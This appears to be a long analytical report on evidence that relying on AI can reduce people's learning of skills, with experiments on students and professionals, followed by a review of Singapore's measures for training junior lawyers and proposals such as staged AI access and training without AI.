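Liu and colleagues wanted larger samples than some earlier studies, including Shen and Tamkin's, so they recruited 1,222 Americans online for three randomised trials. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems. One group could use GPT-5 on the first 12. It already had the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning. On the last three problems, this group solved fewer than the other participants and skipped more (20% against 11%). The researchers took skipping as a sign that people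 were giving up more easily.

The researchers pointed out a flaw in the first trial, which excluded anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. People who were bad at fractions could pass this test with AI but not alone. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the group without AI, but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the AI group may simply have kept more of its weak members.

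In the second trial, the researchers tested everyone on easy fractions before introducing the AI and used those results to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank, with the AI group scoring 71% and the others 77%, an effect of −0.20. The difference in skipping was small enough to be chance. The third trial used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, the American college admissions test. The AI group answered 76% of the final questions correctly and the others 89%, an effect of −0.42.

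The harm appeared three times, in two kinds of task, though the best fraction trial found less of it than the first. It is less clear what the harm consisted of, since people don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes. The AI group had missed some practice, and they may also have resented doing by hand what a machine had just been doing for them. Their pay didn't depend on getting the answers right, so they presumably tried less hard than a lawyer with a client waiting would.

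### Paying for help with puzzles

Wu and colleagues deducted points for using AI help to see whether people who used less of it would learn more. In a study published in September 2026, they asked American graduates to put six objects in order using five clues. The participants worked alone, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again. In the middle period, one group had no help. The other two could ask a simulated AI, which was always right, to reveal the position of one object. Asking lost them 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other, and a solved puzzle earned one point.

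The 124 people in the final analysis got faster with practice. By the end, those without AI placed 1.95 more correct objects per minute than at the start, compared with gains of 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.32 for those with cheap help. These differences could easily be chance, though they fall in the order one would expect if help gets in the way of learning. The three groups ended up equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took longer, at 112 seconds per puzzle against 92 for those without AI. The experiment was a weak test because 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did.

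How long people worked before asking for help predicted their progress better than how often they asked. An extra minute of independent work during the 20 minutes predicted a 1.5% rise in accuracy at the end and a 2.5% drop in the time taken. But people chose how long to persist, and those who enjoy puzzles may both persist longer and improve faster.

Wu and colleagues also tried to predict people's final speed from their speed in the middle period. The predictions were too high for people who had used AI and too low for those who hadn't. A partner who judges juniors by the memos they write with AI could make the same mistake.

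### When people learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes found that AI helped. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in the United States, 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write a 500-word essay on it. About half the students, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, while the rest had ordinary sources such as Google and Wikipedia. Everyone then took a short test without any help, and a longer, unannounced one a week later.

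Students without AI averaged 56.3% on the first test, and those allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher, an effect size of 0.28. A week later the gap was 3.9 points, an effect size of 0.21. A gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time if AI made no difference, so a lasting benefit is likely but not certain. The AI group's unaided essays were also somewhat better a week later, though that result is similarly uncertain.

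Cheating accounts for part of the immediate effect. Students who had been allowed AI for the essay were more likely to use forbidden help on the test that followed, and excluding those who admitted cheating cuts the effect from 0.28 to 0.15. The smaller gain on the later test is easier to trust because no one admitted cheating on it and the supervisors saw none.

These figures come from the October 2026 revision. In the March version, for a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, Contractor and Reyes gave the later gain as 0.27 in one place and 0.20 in another, and attributed 40% of the immediate gain to cheating. The later gain was positive in both versions, but its size evidently depends on the analysis.

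AI didn't save these students any time. Both groups used nearly all of their 35 minutes, and the AI group spent slightly more of that time reading and searching and slightly less writing. In the Minnesota trial, by contrast, the law students who used AI finished their first memo somewhat sooner. Contractor and Reyes warn that students outside a laboratory may use AI to finish sooner, and that the study's results don't show that widespread use would raise learning overall.

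They also combined 14 other randomised studies in which people learned with AI and were then tested without it. The average effect was a gain of 0.19, so the Turkish and fraction results are not typical of the field. However, several of those studies used specially designed tutors instead of ordinary chatbots, and research in this field has known weaknesses. Fan cites one review in which only 21% of 56 studies had enough participants to meet minimum standards, and another, on mathematics, that found signs that disappointing results often go unpublished.

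### Asking for answers or doing the thinking

Differences in how people use AI may explain much of the conflict between these results. At the end of their second trial, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had mainly used it:

| Use of AI during practice | People | Later problems solved without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for answers | 189 | 65% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% |
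| Had AI but didn't use it | 37 | 89% |
| Had no AI | 277 | 77% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as people who had practised alone. Most of the loss was among those who asked for answers.

Contractor and Reyes saw something similar in their students' chat logs. The 46 who used AI only to explain things or comment on their work were still ahead of the comparison group on the test a week later. Another seven had the AI do the work. Their essays were far better than the comparison group's on the day, by 1.5 standard deviations, but no better a week later. Seven students are too few to settle much, but the engineers in Shen and Tamkin's study who asked the AI to explain its code also learned more than those who left the coding to it.

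Research on learning that predates generative AI offers an explanation. People remember more when they have to recall things, try an approach and correct their own mistakes, even though this makes practice slower and less pleasant. Psychologists call these "desirable difficulties". When an AI supplies the answer, it removes the difficulty and the person learns less. An AI that explains a confusing passage leaves most of the work to the learner and may keep a beginner from getting stuck.

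But people in these comparisons chose how to use the AI, which may have skewed the results. In the table, the 37 participants who ignored the AI solved 89% of the later problems, compared with 77% for people who never had it. Ignoring a chatbot can't teach anyone fractions, so these participants were probably more able or more determined to begin with, even though the groups had scored about the same on the easy problems at the start. Similarly, some of those who asked for answers may have been less interested from the start and would have done badly anyway.

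Randomly steering people towards one kind of use avoids part of this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that did this, including the Turkish one, using methods such as hints, written guidance or compulsory note-taking. In four of them, people steered towards doing more of the thinking later scored between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations higher. In one of the other two, a tutor designed to guide students did no better than ordinary ChatGPT, and in the other, written guidance made students paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam results.

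These experiments make it fairly likely that the kind of help matters. Fan points out, however, that researchers can assign a tool but can't control how people think when they use it. A student may read a hint without thinking about it, or test every step of a complete answer. More effort also isn't always better. In a semester-long trial of 329 students that Fan describes, those whose feedback only prompted them to reflect were much less likely to revise their work than those whose feedback told them what to do.

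### Can experts get worse?

The people in these experiments were mostly learning something new. The best-known evidence that AI may erode skills people already have comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared how often doctors at several medical centres detected adenomas without AI's help before and after it was introduced. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) reports that the detection rate in these unassisted examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

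A fall of about a fifth would be serious, and the task is somewhat like checking a memo for omissions, since the doctor has to notice something nobody has pointed out. But the study compares two periods, and other things may have changed besides AI. Adenomas are more common in older people, so a younger set of patients would have lowered the detection rate. Doctors may have become busier and spent less time on each examination. They may also have used AI for the patients who worried them most, so that the patients examined without it had fewer growths to find. Any of these would lower the rate even if the doctors were as skilled as before.

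It would have helped to compare these clinics with similar ones that hadn't adopted AI. If the detection rate at those clinics had stayed level over the same months, AI would look much more likely to be the cause. Randomly choosing which doctors got the AI would have been better still, and the study is a good reason to run such a trial.

Aviation has a longer record with automation. Trattner cites research showing that pilots of automated aircraft get worse at skills they rarely practise, especially mental ones such as navigating and recalling procedures. Legal research is also a mental skill, so this result is more worrying for lawyers than a loss of manual skill would be. However, Karny and colleagues (2024) detected no loss of skill after giving people AI help with a series of decisions in a changing situation. The participants did better while they had the help, but the researchers detected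 no lasting gain.

### Months and years

Few studies have followed learners for long. Fan describes a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which 120 students studied either with unrestricted access to a chatbot or in the traditional way. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. The gap at Middlebury was only a week, and the result there was in the opposite direction.

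To study changes over several years, researchers have had to rely on records of students' ordinary work. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses data from ALEKS, an online maths platform run by the publisher McGraw Hill, where most of the authors work. It compares word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to manipulate a graph on the screen. Over the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning to solve word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems.

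In supervised tests, where students couldn't use AI, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems. For example, a student who used to get 70% of word problems right would now get about 64%. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, as one would expect if students were using AI when nobody was watching.

That contrast is hard to explain without AI, though the researchers couldn't see which students used it. The size of the drop in supervised results is also uncertain. Although the platform has millions of records, the estimate is based on 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%.

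Strömberg and colleagues (2026) followed 26,811 secondary school students in China for 30 months. Trattner reports that after students started using AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. Students chose when to start, so the estimated effect depends on assumptions about how they would have scored without it. According to Contractor and Reyes, the drop in exam scores was concentrated among students who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but spent as long on homework as their classmates scored equally well in exams.

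This finding is more relevant to Menon's warning than a 15-minute experiment with fractions, because it suggests that the harm may depend on how much time people still spend on the work, and law firms buy AI largely to save time.

### From fractions to law firms

In law firms, unlike in most of these experiments, a teacher corrects the same person's work for years. Cline (2026), in *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, argues that lawyers develop their core skills mainly through this supervised work. A partner who supervises well should notice when a junior doesn't understand the law, and may be able to correct the misunderstanding before it does lasting harm. Juniors also have a career at stake, unlike people earning $3.40 for an online test. For both reasons, the danger to lawyers could be smaller than the experiments suggest.

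But AI could make those corrections less useful. In the fraction trials, anyone who entered a wrong answer saw the right one. People who copied the AI's answers were rarely wrong, so they learned little about their own mistakes. Similarly, if a law firm partner corrects a memo that a junior got from AI, the comments will address the AI's reasoning, and the junior may never discover what they would have got wrong themselves.

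Nobody can work out the effect of five years of AI use by multiplying the effect of 15 minutes. A junior who misses a little practice on each of several hundred memos may end up far behind, or may learn after a few embarrassing mistakes when not to use AI. The fraction problems in Liu and colleagues' trials also had one right answer each, which the questions clients pay lawyers to answer seldom have.

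Most of the experiments also tested whether people could do a task without AI, while Menon was worried about whether they could check the AI's work. Trattner describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues (2026) that came closer to testing this. Participants judged whether claims were true, with and without AI. They did better with AI, but their unaided judgments showed no detectable improvement over time. On new claims judged straight after using AI, they became less accurate from week to week. The study had no comparable group without AI, so something else, such as boredom, may have caused the decline.

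A trial with patent lawyers resembles legal practice much more closely. David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, planned it with colleagues there and at Google, whose patents the participating firms draft. According to the registration, Autor (2025), *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, up to 350 junior and senior lawyers would take part. Some would learn to use an AI drafting tool and have access to it in their daily work for three months, while the others worked as usual. All of them would draft parts of a patent and critique two sample drafts at the beginning and end of the trial, and graders would score the work without knowing who had used AI.

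Contractor and Reyes found that using the AI tool improved the work senior lawyers later did without AI, but not the juniors'. This doesn't confirm Menon's prediction, because the juniors failed to improve but weren't shown to get worse, and three months is a small part of a lawyer's training. The result is still discouraging for any firm that expects juniors to learn the craft by using the tool. The seniors may have gained more because they already knew what a good patent draft looks like, and so could tell which of the AI's suggestions were worth learning from.

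## What is Singapore doing to train its lawyers?

Singapore has lengthened its lawyers' apprenticeship and is adding courses, chances to argue in court and a lot of AI training. Some of this began before Menon's warning, and much of it aims to keep lawyers in the profession or help them use AI well. One law school bans first-year students from using legal AI tools, the rule that most directly protects beginners' chance to practise their skills. None of the main measures appears to test whether practising lawyers can work without AI or find its mistakes.

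### The committee and its workstreams

The Future of the Legal Profession Committee is responsible for coordinating the response. It was formed at the end of 2025, according to *Incoming Chief Justice Sushil Nair* (Poh, 2026). *Speech by Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon at the Legal Profession Symposium 2026* (Menon, 2026) names its three co-chairs: Hri Kumar Nair, a judge of the Court of Appeal; Valerie Thean, a Deputy Attorney-General; and Luke Goh, the most senior civil servant at the Ministry of Law. A steering committee led by the Chief Justice and the Minister for Law guides the co-chairs. The members come from the government, the courts, law firms, companies' legal teams, universities and professional bodies.

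By April 2026 the steering committee had picked its priorities, which Menon listed as AI's impact on practice and legal education, sustainable careers, and Singapore's competitiveness as a legal hub. At the symposium on 29 July he described three workstreams:

- Business and Leadership Skills: teach lawyers how to supervise, communicate and develop their staff.
- Bridging Legal Education and Industry: set up regular feedback between law schools, SILE and employers, and a Future Lawyers Network to show students earlier what practice is like.
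- Sustainability and Wellbeing: rethink how firms organise, supervise and value legal work, and promote healthier workplaces.

The Singapore Academy of Law's *Workstreams* page lists five workstreams, including one on work abroad and one on AI, though Menon didn't describe the AI workstream that day. *Harnessing AI Effectively*, the academy's introduction to it, gives its priority as equipping lawyers to use AI "with competence, judgment and appropriate supervision". That is close to what Menon asked for in January, when he said lawyers must remain in control of AI. The introduction gives less detail on how lawyers would gain that competence if AI does the work through which they used to gain it.

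When he closed the symposium, Tong announced that the committee would set up a Singapore Council on AI for Legal Excellence (SCALE), with members from the profession, universities, technology companies and the public sector. Its three tasks are to understand how AI is changing legal work, jobs and skills, to strengthen AI education, and to examine how AI is changing law firms' structures and business models. The first task could fill a large gap, since Tong's ministry had told Parliament in May that it did not directly track AI's effect on juniors' workload. Tong didn't name any members or give a starting date.

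The committee does not appear to have published recommendations since. Leaders from the courts, the government, the Academy and the larger firms arranged to meet the morning after the symposium to review its ideas. Some will need further consultation or a pilot, according to the Singapore Academy of Law's *Finding Sustainable Solutions* (2026).

### A longer apprenticeship

The largest change to beginners' training came in January 2025, before the warning. Practice training grew from six months to a year, under the rules described in the Law Society of Singapore's *Guide on the New Practice Training Framework*. Trainees get limited rights to practise after six months and may spend up to three months in an approved company's legal department, according to the Ministry of Law's *Strengthening the Professional Training Regime for Lawyers in Singapore*.

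The Singapore Institute of Legal Education (SILE) also raised the standard of the Part B bar examinations from 2024. According to its *Notice on New Admission Regime*, some papers may require candidates to draft submissions or pleadings (the documents that set out each side's case). Candidates presumably sit these papers without AI, which would make the papers one of the few tests of a future lawyer's unassisted drafting.

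Tong was unenthusiastic about the doubled training period after watching one cohort go through it, though six more months of supervised work ought to help with the problem Menon described. He said of poor-quality training that "more time will not produce better lawyers," and he thought it might even make things worse. He remembered the first time a letter of his was heavily amended, when it came back with so much red on it that he told his mentor it was no longer his. He thought young lawyers still learn by doing the work and getting honest feedback on it.

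Tong didn't mention that a trainee who drafts a pleading alone and one who tidies up an AI's draft may both be able to tick off the same task on their checklists, despite having had very different practice. The extra six months will build drafting skill only if supervisors find out how trainees produced their drafts. The compulsory courses won't make up for a supervisor who doesn't ask, because the Law Society of Singapore's *Courses for Practice Trainees* lists nothing on research or on checking AI's work.

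The timing of the reform also makes AI's effect harder to see. If lawyers who trained for a year are as skilled as those who trained for six months, AI may have done no harm, or the longer training may have made up for the harm it did.

### Courses for junior lawyers

In April Menon said structured training could help make up for lost practice and would become "more important than ever". His main example was the Junior Lawyer Professional Certification Programme, which he called the first structured, skills-based programme specifically for Singapore's junior lawyers. It covers legal innovation, the business of law, client management, and specialised subjects for disputes and corporate lawyers. Judges and senior practitioners contribute to it.

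The Singapore Academy of Law launched a Training Pledge at the programme's opening conference on 21 May 2025. It now supports the pledge with quarterly lunchtime seminars for legal leaders and training staff, according to its *Future of the Legal Profession*. The Academy is also piloting LexLearn, a subscription that lets members take as many of its courses as they like at no extra cost.

These courses will probably be useful, but they provide far fewer hours of training than AI may take away. In 2025, Singapore raised its continuing professional development requirement to 16 points, and lawyers generally earn about one point per course hour. Tong has said that AI can free up nearly 240 hours a year. If all those hours would otherwise have gone to a junior's research and drafting, 16 hours of classes would replace about one in fifteen of them.

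An hour with a good teacher may be worth several hours of sorting documents, so the comparison exaggerates the loss. How much of that loss a course makes up will depend on what lawyers do in it. They get some of the old practice in concentrated form if they research a problem, write the memo and have a judge critique it in detail, rather than just listening to a talk on legal innovation.

The Legal Industry Framework for Training and Education, or LIFTED, sets out the skills lawyers should have at each stage of their careers. The Academy introduced the version for disputes and corporate lawyers in May 2025 and the one for in-house lawyers that October. In January Menon promised a roadmap to help lawyers spot gaps in their skills and choose courses, as well as accreditation for training providers.

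A junior lawyer could learn from LIFTED that research is an expected skill, but would still have to judge whether they had it. As the previous sections showed, people who have worked with AI are not very good at judging what it has done for them. The framework would be more useful if it included a test of the skills it lists.

### What the law schools changed

The law schools have done the most to make beginners work unaided. The National University of Singapore (NUS) was due to move almost all compulsory first- and second-year courses from open-book to semi closed-book exams from 3 August 2026, according to a report on Singapore Law Watch. NUS also banned first-year students from using legal AI tools such as Harvey. Singapore Management University was introducing its own measures the same month, and the Singapore University of Social Sciences was still finalising its policies.

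The exams probably matter more than the ban. A student at home can ask a general chatbot instead, and ChatGPT was about as accurate as the specialist tools in Vals AI's 2025 tests. But a student who lets AI do the reading all term will struggle in an exam that limits what they can bring. This kind of exam could also help show whether AI gave the Minnesota students a better understanding or just better notes, because students with fewer notes have to rely more on what they understand.

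In November, NUS joined a scheme run by Legora, a legal AI company, that gives staff and students free access to Legora's platform for research, document review and drafting. *NUS Law joins Legora's legal AI scholars programme* (Laguilles, 2026) reported that students will start using the platform only once they have the foundations. Tan Cheng Han, who is president of the Law Society and a professor and chief strategy officer at the law faculty, said that good lawyering "still starts with reading cases closely". He didn't say in which year students would start using the platform or how the faculty would decide that they were ready.

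This order fits the Minnesota trial, in which the students who benefited from AI were already past their first year. It also suits Legora, whose regional vice-president said that NUS graduates will use the platform in legal practice. Legora has a commercial reason to teach students how to use its product and less reason to teach them when not to use it, though NUS says it will cover both.

Tong's ministry will also review legal education. He has suggested, as an idea worth exploring, that students could spend one or two semesters in a law firm, the Legal Aid Bureau or the Public Defender's Office instead of the usual few weeks or months. This would give students real work early on, but those at firms full of AI tools might spend their semesters learning to prompt them.

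### More chances to argue in court

Several measures give young litigators experience arguing in court, which Menon said they had been losing since before AI. The Young Independent Counsel Scheme lets young lawyers assist the court on novel or complex legal questions. It used to cover only cases in the General Division of the High Court. Menon announced in January that the courts would extend it to the Court of Appeal and the High Court's Appellate Division, and they had done so by April.

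This scheme is relevant to the warning because AI tools have tended to do worse on novel questions, so a young lawyer who takes one on has to research it and work out an argument. The lawyer then has to answer a judge's questions, and a memo they don't understand won't be much help. But the scheme can reach only as many people as the court has suitable cases for, and it does nothing for lawyers who never go to court.

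A renewed Advocacy Pledge, which is voluntary, could reach more young lawyers. Firms that sign it promise to develop young advocates in a more structured way, with speaking opportunities, supervision and feedback. Tong floated the stronger idea that junior lawyers should ordinarily argue certain simple or low-value cases, though he admitted that "simple" is hard to define. He also encouraged young lawyers to volunteer for legal aid work. He said corporate lawyers also develop by leading negotiations and running deals, but he proposed no scheme for them.

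Tong called such opportunities the countermeasures to AI, because AI can sort, read and summarise documents but can't replace a lawyer's judgment and instinct. If Menon is right that juniors acquire judgment partly through research and drafting, this plan has a gap, because a young advocate who has argued many hearings but done little research might speak confidently with a weak sense of the law. Nobody has tested this, and arguing real cases could teach judgment faster than research did.

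### Training in AI

Singapore's AI training has grown quickly. The Academy has published two editions of a guide to prompt engineering, or writing instructions that get good results from AI. It has also worked with Microsoft on hands-on clinics and practical guides for lawyers. The government has been helping firms pay for and adopt technology, most recently through the LIFT programme.

The largest scheme, AIxLegal, involves the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which develops Singapore's digital economy (see Elysia Tan, *SCS launches AI skills pathway; IMDA introduces legal sector AI fluency programmes*, The Business Times, 20 August 2026). The Academy's course teaches practising lawyers to use AI for research, drafting and case analysis, and will later expand into criminal and family law. A parallel course for in-house teams focuses on contracts and managing documents, according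 to the Singapore Corporate Counsel Association's *Singapore Lawyers Can Now Get AI Training as 2,000 Tech Opportunities Open*.

Research, drafting and analysis are three of the four skills that Menon said AI might compromise. Teaching lawyers to use AI for this work should reduce careless mistakes, and most new lawyers already use the tools. But the better the course is, the more of this work lawyers will give to AI. That mostly benefits a partner who learned to research 20 years ago, but a second-year lawyer may become very good at directing a tool without being able to fully judge its answers.

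Since 2025, lawyers have also been able to search the research database LawNet by asking a question in ordinary language. The latest version, LawNet 4.0, summarises the relevant points and links to the primary sources. Menon said that later upgrades would direct users to judgments and textbooks that mention a particular statutory provision, which could help the junior in the oven example find the rule on part payment.

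LawNet already had some AI safeguards. According to Asia News Network's *New AI service to help lawyers go through 15,000 judgments*, it introduced a service in 2024 that used AI to summarise judgments, highlighted passages that seemed to depart from the original, and labelled each paragraph with its source. These features make the summaries easier to check for readers who choose to do so.

Singapore lawyers also use LawNet to check what other AI tools produce, and it now shows them an AI summary of its own. A junior who compares a chatbot's memo with that summary, without opening the judgments, has arguably used one AI tool to confirm another, which the courts forbid. The sources are one click away, but a junior in a hurry may not open them.

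### Which measures replace lost practice?

The measures differ a lot in how far they have got and in which problem they address:

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Main problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| One-year practice training | Running since January 2025 | Too little supervised practice |
| Junior Lawyer programme | Running | Gaps in practical and business skills |
| LIFTED | Running, with additions planned | Haphazard training |
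| NUS exams and first-year AI ban | Introduced for August 2026 | Students leaning on AI too early |
| Young Independent Counsel Scheme | Running, extended in 2026 | Too little time in court |
| AIxLegal, guides and clinics | Running | Lack of AI fluency |
| LawNet 4.0 | Running, with additions planned | Slow research |
| Leadership and wellbeing workstreams | Partly running | Attrition and poor mentoring |
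| SCALE | Announced in July 2026 | Lack of evidence about AI |
| Simple cases for juniors; semesters in practice | Ideas | Too little real responsibility |

Very little in the table guarantees qualified lawyers practice in research and first drafts, the tasks at the centre of the warning. For example, nothing in it requires a firm to give a second-year lawyer a question to research without AI. Better mentoring would help indirectly, because a partner who explains a correction teaches juniors some of what they used to learn from routine work. But a firm could treat its juniors much better and still let AI do their research.

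Even less is being done to test lawyers' skills. University and bar exams are the best checks on unassisted skill, but people sit them before they start practising, so the exams can't detect a decline that happens at work. There seems to be no comparable test of whether lawyers can spot AI errors. Tong cited Stanford, where students look for mistakes in AI-generated legal advice, as one of several foreign examples that Singapore should study.

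### Ideas from the July symposium

Participants at the symposium discussed the risk Menon had raised, and their proposals addressed it more directly. According to the Singapore Academy of Law, they suggested defining the skills lawyers should acquire independently, requiring juniors to question and verify AI's output, and keeping time for seniors to explain their strategy and corrections.

Defining those skills could matter most. If the Academy added to LIFTED a list of tasks that every lawyer should be able to do without AI, supervisors would know which skills to protect and examiners would know which to test. Reading a judgment surely belongs on the list and sorting 10,000 emails by date probably doesn't, but the profession could argue for a long time about whether to include writing the first draft of a standard contract.

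Two of the four winning entries at a related hackathon, which drew 38 teams, also dealt with juniors' work. One team proposed a tool that checks a document's citations against authoritative Singapore sources and flags the doubtful ones. Like existing lookup tools, it would catch invented cases but not omissions, and juniors would have one less thing to check by hand.

The other team wanted to use AI to turn a senior lawyer's revisions into structured feedback that explains each change to the junior. This could provide some of the teaching that partners don't have time for, as long as the partner's reasons were clear enough for an AI to work out. Juniors would learn most when they had written the draft themselves, since otherwise the feedback would explain someone else's mistakes.

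### The next Chief Justice and the Observatory

In his first public speech since the government announced his appointment, Menon's successor, Sushil Nair, promised the July symposium that the work "will continue unabated" (Lum, 2026, *Incoming Chief Justice wants to ensure lawyers have sustainable careers*). Nair helped to run Drew & Napier, a large Singapore firm, before he became a judge. He said he had seen some teams keep most of their young lawyers despite heavy workloads, while others kept losing them. He attributed much of the difference to the teams' leaders.

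Accounts of his speech cover workloads, mentoring, bullying and keeping talent, but mention no remarks on AI or lost skills. The symposium's theme was sustainable careers, so this omission may be weak evidence of his priorities. He wanted the profession to test its solutions, evaluate the results and refine them.

In July, Menon said the Legal Profession Observatory, a joint project of the Academy and Singapore Management University, would provide the data needed to judge the reforms over time. He didn't say what it would measure, and it does not seem to have reported any findings yet. Wellbeing surveys and records of who leaves practice would be the easiest data to collect, and would be suitable for evaluating most of the committee's work. To test the warning that AI may erode young lawyers' skills, the Observatory would also have to ask each new cohort to solve research problems without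 AI and correct flawed memos.

Singapore would do well to start measuring students' and lawyers' skills soon. The first NUS students to face the AI ban entered in August 2026 and could be compared with the class above them, though the change in exams would make any difference harder to interpret. It is already too late to collect a baseline for practising lawyers from before generative AI.

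## How else could juniors learn, and who would pay?

Juniors could still practise research, analysis and drafting after AI takes over most of the paid work, but someone would have to set aside time for it. Judges, professors and law firms have suggested several ways to do this. All seem plausible, but there is no long-term evidence on whether any of them produces better lawyers.

| Proposal | How it should build skill | Evidence so far | Main cost |
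|---|---|---|---|
| Training without AI | Juniors do the whole task and learn from their own mistakes | In several experiments outside law, people who practised alone later beat those who had asked AI for answers | Hours that no client pays for |
| Deliberate friction | Chosen tasks stay difficult, and a senior corrects the result | The same experiments, none of them in a law firm | Slower work and seniors' time |
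| Staged access | Beginners learn to judge legal work before they get AI | Upper-year students in Minnesota benefited from AI, but the trial had no first-years | Supervised exams and a later start with AI |
| AI tutors and simulators | Juniors get a lot of cheap practice with instant feedback | Law students in Beijing learned with AI and still knew much of it a month later | Software, and people to check what it teaches |
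| Earlier client work | Juniors see how seniors decide and take on a growing share | Surgeons train this way, but there is little research in law | The most expensive lawyers' time |

### Training some lawyers without AI

Lord Sales, the deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, made the most demanding proposal at a conference in November 2026. Hilborne (2026), in *Sales*, reports that he suggested "protected parts" of legal education and professional development in which people would have to research, analyse, draft and reason for themselves. Those are the four skills on Menon's list. Sales thinks lawyers acquire them by reading 50 cases until they can tell which ones matter, and by making bad points and learning why they are bad.

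Sales said that some lawyers may need to train without AI, and only for parts of their training. The headline on Hilborne's report, an instruction to train the lawyers of the future without AI, omits both limits.

He also expected the profession to shrink. Firms may pick a small "expert cadre" and invest heavily in it, because those lawyers will eventually supervise the AI. Total training costs could still fall. A firm that used to train 20 juniors and now trains 5, spending three times as much on each, would spend a quarter less overall.

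Choosing the five would be difficult. Large firms have traditionally hired many juniors and found out over several years which ones had good judgment. A firm with a small cadre has to guess much earlier, probably from university grades and interviews. It also has fewer replacements if two of the five leave. The lawyers outside the cadre would presumably still advise people, using AI tools whose output they had never learned to check properly.

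Sales applied the argument to judges too. He was open to AI deciding some low-value civil disputes, perhaps with a human court reviewing its decisions. But he said it makes no sense to insist on human checking while "progressively eliminating the training" that equips people to do it. If judges stop researching and writing, he said, their critical faculties will atrophy.

### Keeping some tasks difficult

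Menon's "deliberate friction" is a milder version of the same idea, in which juniors do some tasks by hand or with limited AI. He wanted employers to combine it with structured feedback and "a process of internalisation", by which he presumably meant time for juniors to absorb the feedback.

A firm might limit the help juniors get from AI by letting them use it to find cases but not to summarise them, or to criticise a finished draft but not to write one. The Turkish maths trial suggests that such limits matter, since students who got hints avoided most of the harm that the ordinary chatbot did.

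Feedback probably matters as much as the difficulty of doing the work oneself. Ng (2026), in *If AI does the junior work*, recalls the precedent that seemed perfect to a young lawyer "until someone more experienced explained why it wasn't". A junior who drafts without AI but never hears what was wrong with the draft may keep making the same mistakes, and take longer than they would with AI.

Menon also warned employers not to measure juniors against "unattainable AI benchmarks". If a partner is used to getting a memo in 20 minutes, a junior who spends a day on one will look slow and soon learn to use AI secretly. A firm that wants friction therefore has to judge juniors' speed differently, at least on the tasks it has chosen.

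### When should beginners get AI?

Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, had a different emphasis. In April 2026 he urged law teachers to "embrace the new position", according to the extract in Inner Temple Library's *Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age* (2026). Schools could follow both judges by teaching students to work first without AI and then with it.

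Daniel Schwarcz, who helped run the Minnesota trial, already teaches this way. He told the American Arbitration Association podcast that his first-year students take closed-book exams in a format that prevents them from using AI. He would start teaching them to use it in their second and third years, because people get the most from AI when they can judge the quality of its output, and they need some legal skill of their own to do that. He said he was fairly confident of this but had no empirical evidence.

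To test it, researchers would have to give AI to some first-year students and not others, then compare them later without it.

A fixed date is also a crude way to decide who is ready, because some students can analyse a judgment after three months and some new lawyers still can't. A school or firm could instead let people use AI once they pass a test of unaided research. That would be fairer to quick learners, but someone would have to write and mark the test.

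Staged access costs little compared with the other proposals. Its main disadvantage is that students get less practice with tools their employers will expect them to know. That is probably a small loss, because people can learn to use AI much faster than they can learn law.

### Practising with AI tutors and simulators

AI could also provide some of the practice it takes away. Steven Thiru, president of the Commonwealth Lawyers Association, describes several attempts in *Shaping the Future Lawyer*, a paper he first presented in Kuala Lumpur the day before Menon's warning. The law firm Three Crowns and CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics, launched a platform to train lawyers in cross-examination, the questioning of the other side's witnesses. CodeX also worked with the Flatiron Group on a simulator for mergers and acquisitions.

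Cross-examination is a sensible choice for simulated practice because young advocates rarely get to do it in court, where a bad question can damage the client's case. With a simulated witness, a junior can practise handling evasive answers twenty times in an afternoon without putting a client's case at risk.

Thiru reports no results on whether people who train on these platforms get better at the real tasks. He also counts AgentCourt, a simulated courtroom, among the tools that could sharpen advocacy skills, but its lawyers are AI agents that argue with each other and learn from their own performance. A student could learn something by watching them but would not be practising advocacy.

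The evidence for AI tutors is somewhat better and includes the trial at Tsinghua University. But students in that trial improved much less at writing out an argument than at choosing the right answer. Juniors who practise on a simulator that scores their questions may similarly learn to ask questions that score well but don't always persuade a judge.

### The Harvard essay and its counter-argument

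Roberts and Wilkins (2026), in *The training crisis*, consider whether such substitutes could replace the old apprenticeship. Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins wrote the essay in April for Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession. They argue that a good result from AI depends on four things, which multiply:

result = model × context × AI skills × legal expertise

"Context" means the facts and documents the AI needs, such as the history of a deal. If any of the four factors is close to zero, so is the result. A junior who doesn't know what a good contract looks like will still produce poor work, even with an excellent model, a complete file and clever prompts.

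They mainly argue that people can learn AI skills in weeks or months, while legal expertise takes years because it comes from drafting hundreds of clauses and having a senior partner criticise them harshly. An experienced partner can therefore learn to use AI much faster than a junior can develop judgment. If AI removes the work that builds expertise, the profession loses the skill that is hardest to replace.

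The formula is an illustration, since Roberts and Wilkins did not measure any of its four factors. Taken literally, it also partly undercuts their conclusion, because when factors multiply, doubling one makes up for halving another. A much better model could therefore offset a considerable loss of expertise. Their conclusion follows only if expertise falls very low or better models can't replace what expertise contributes.

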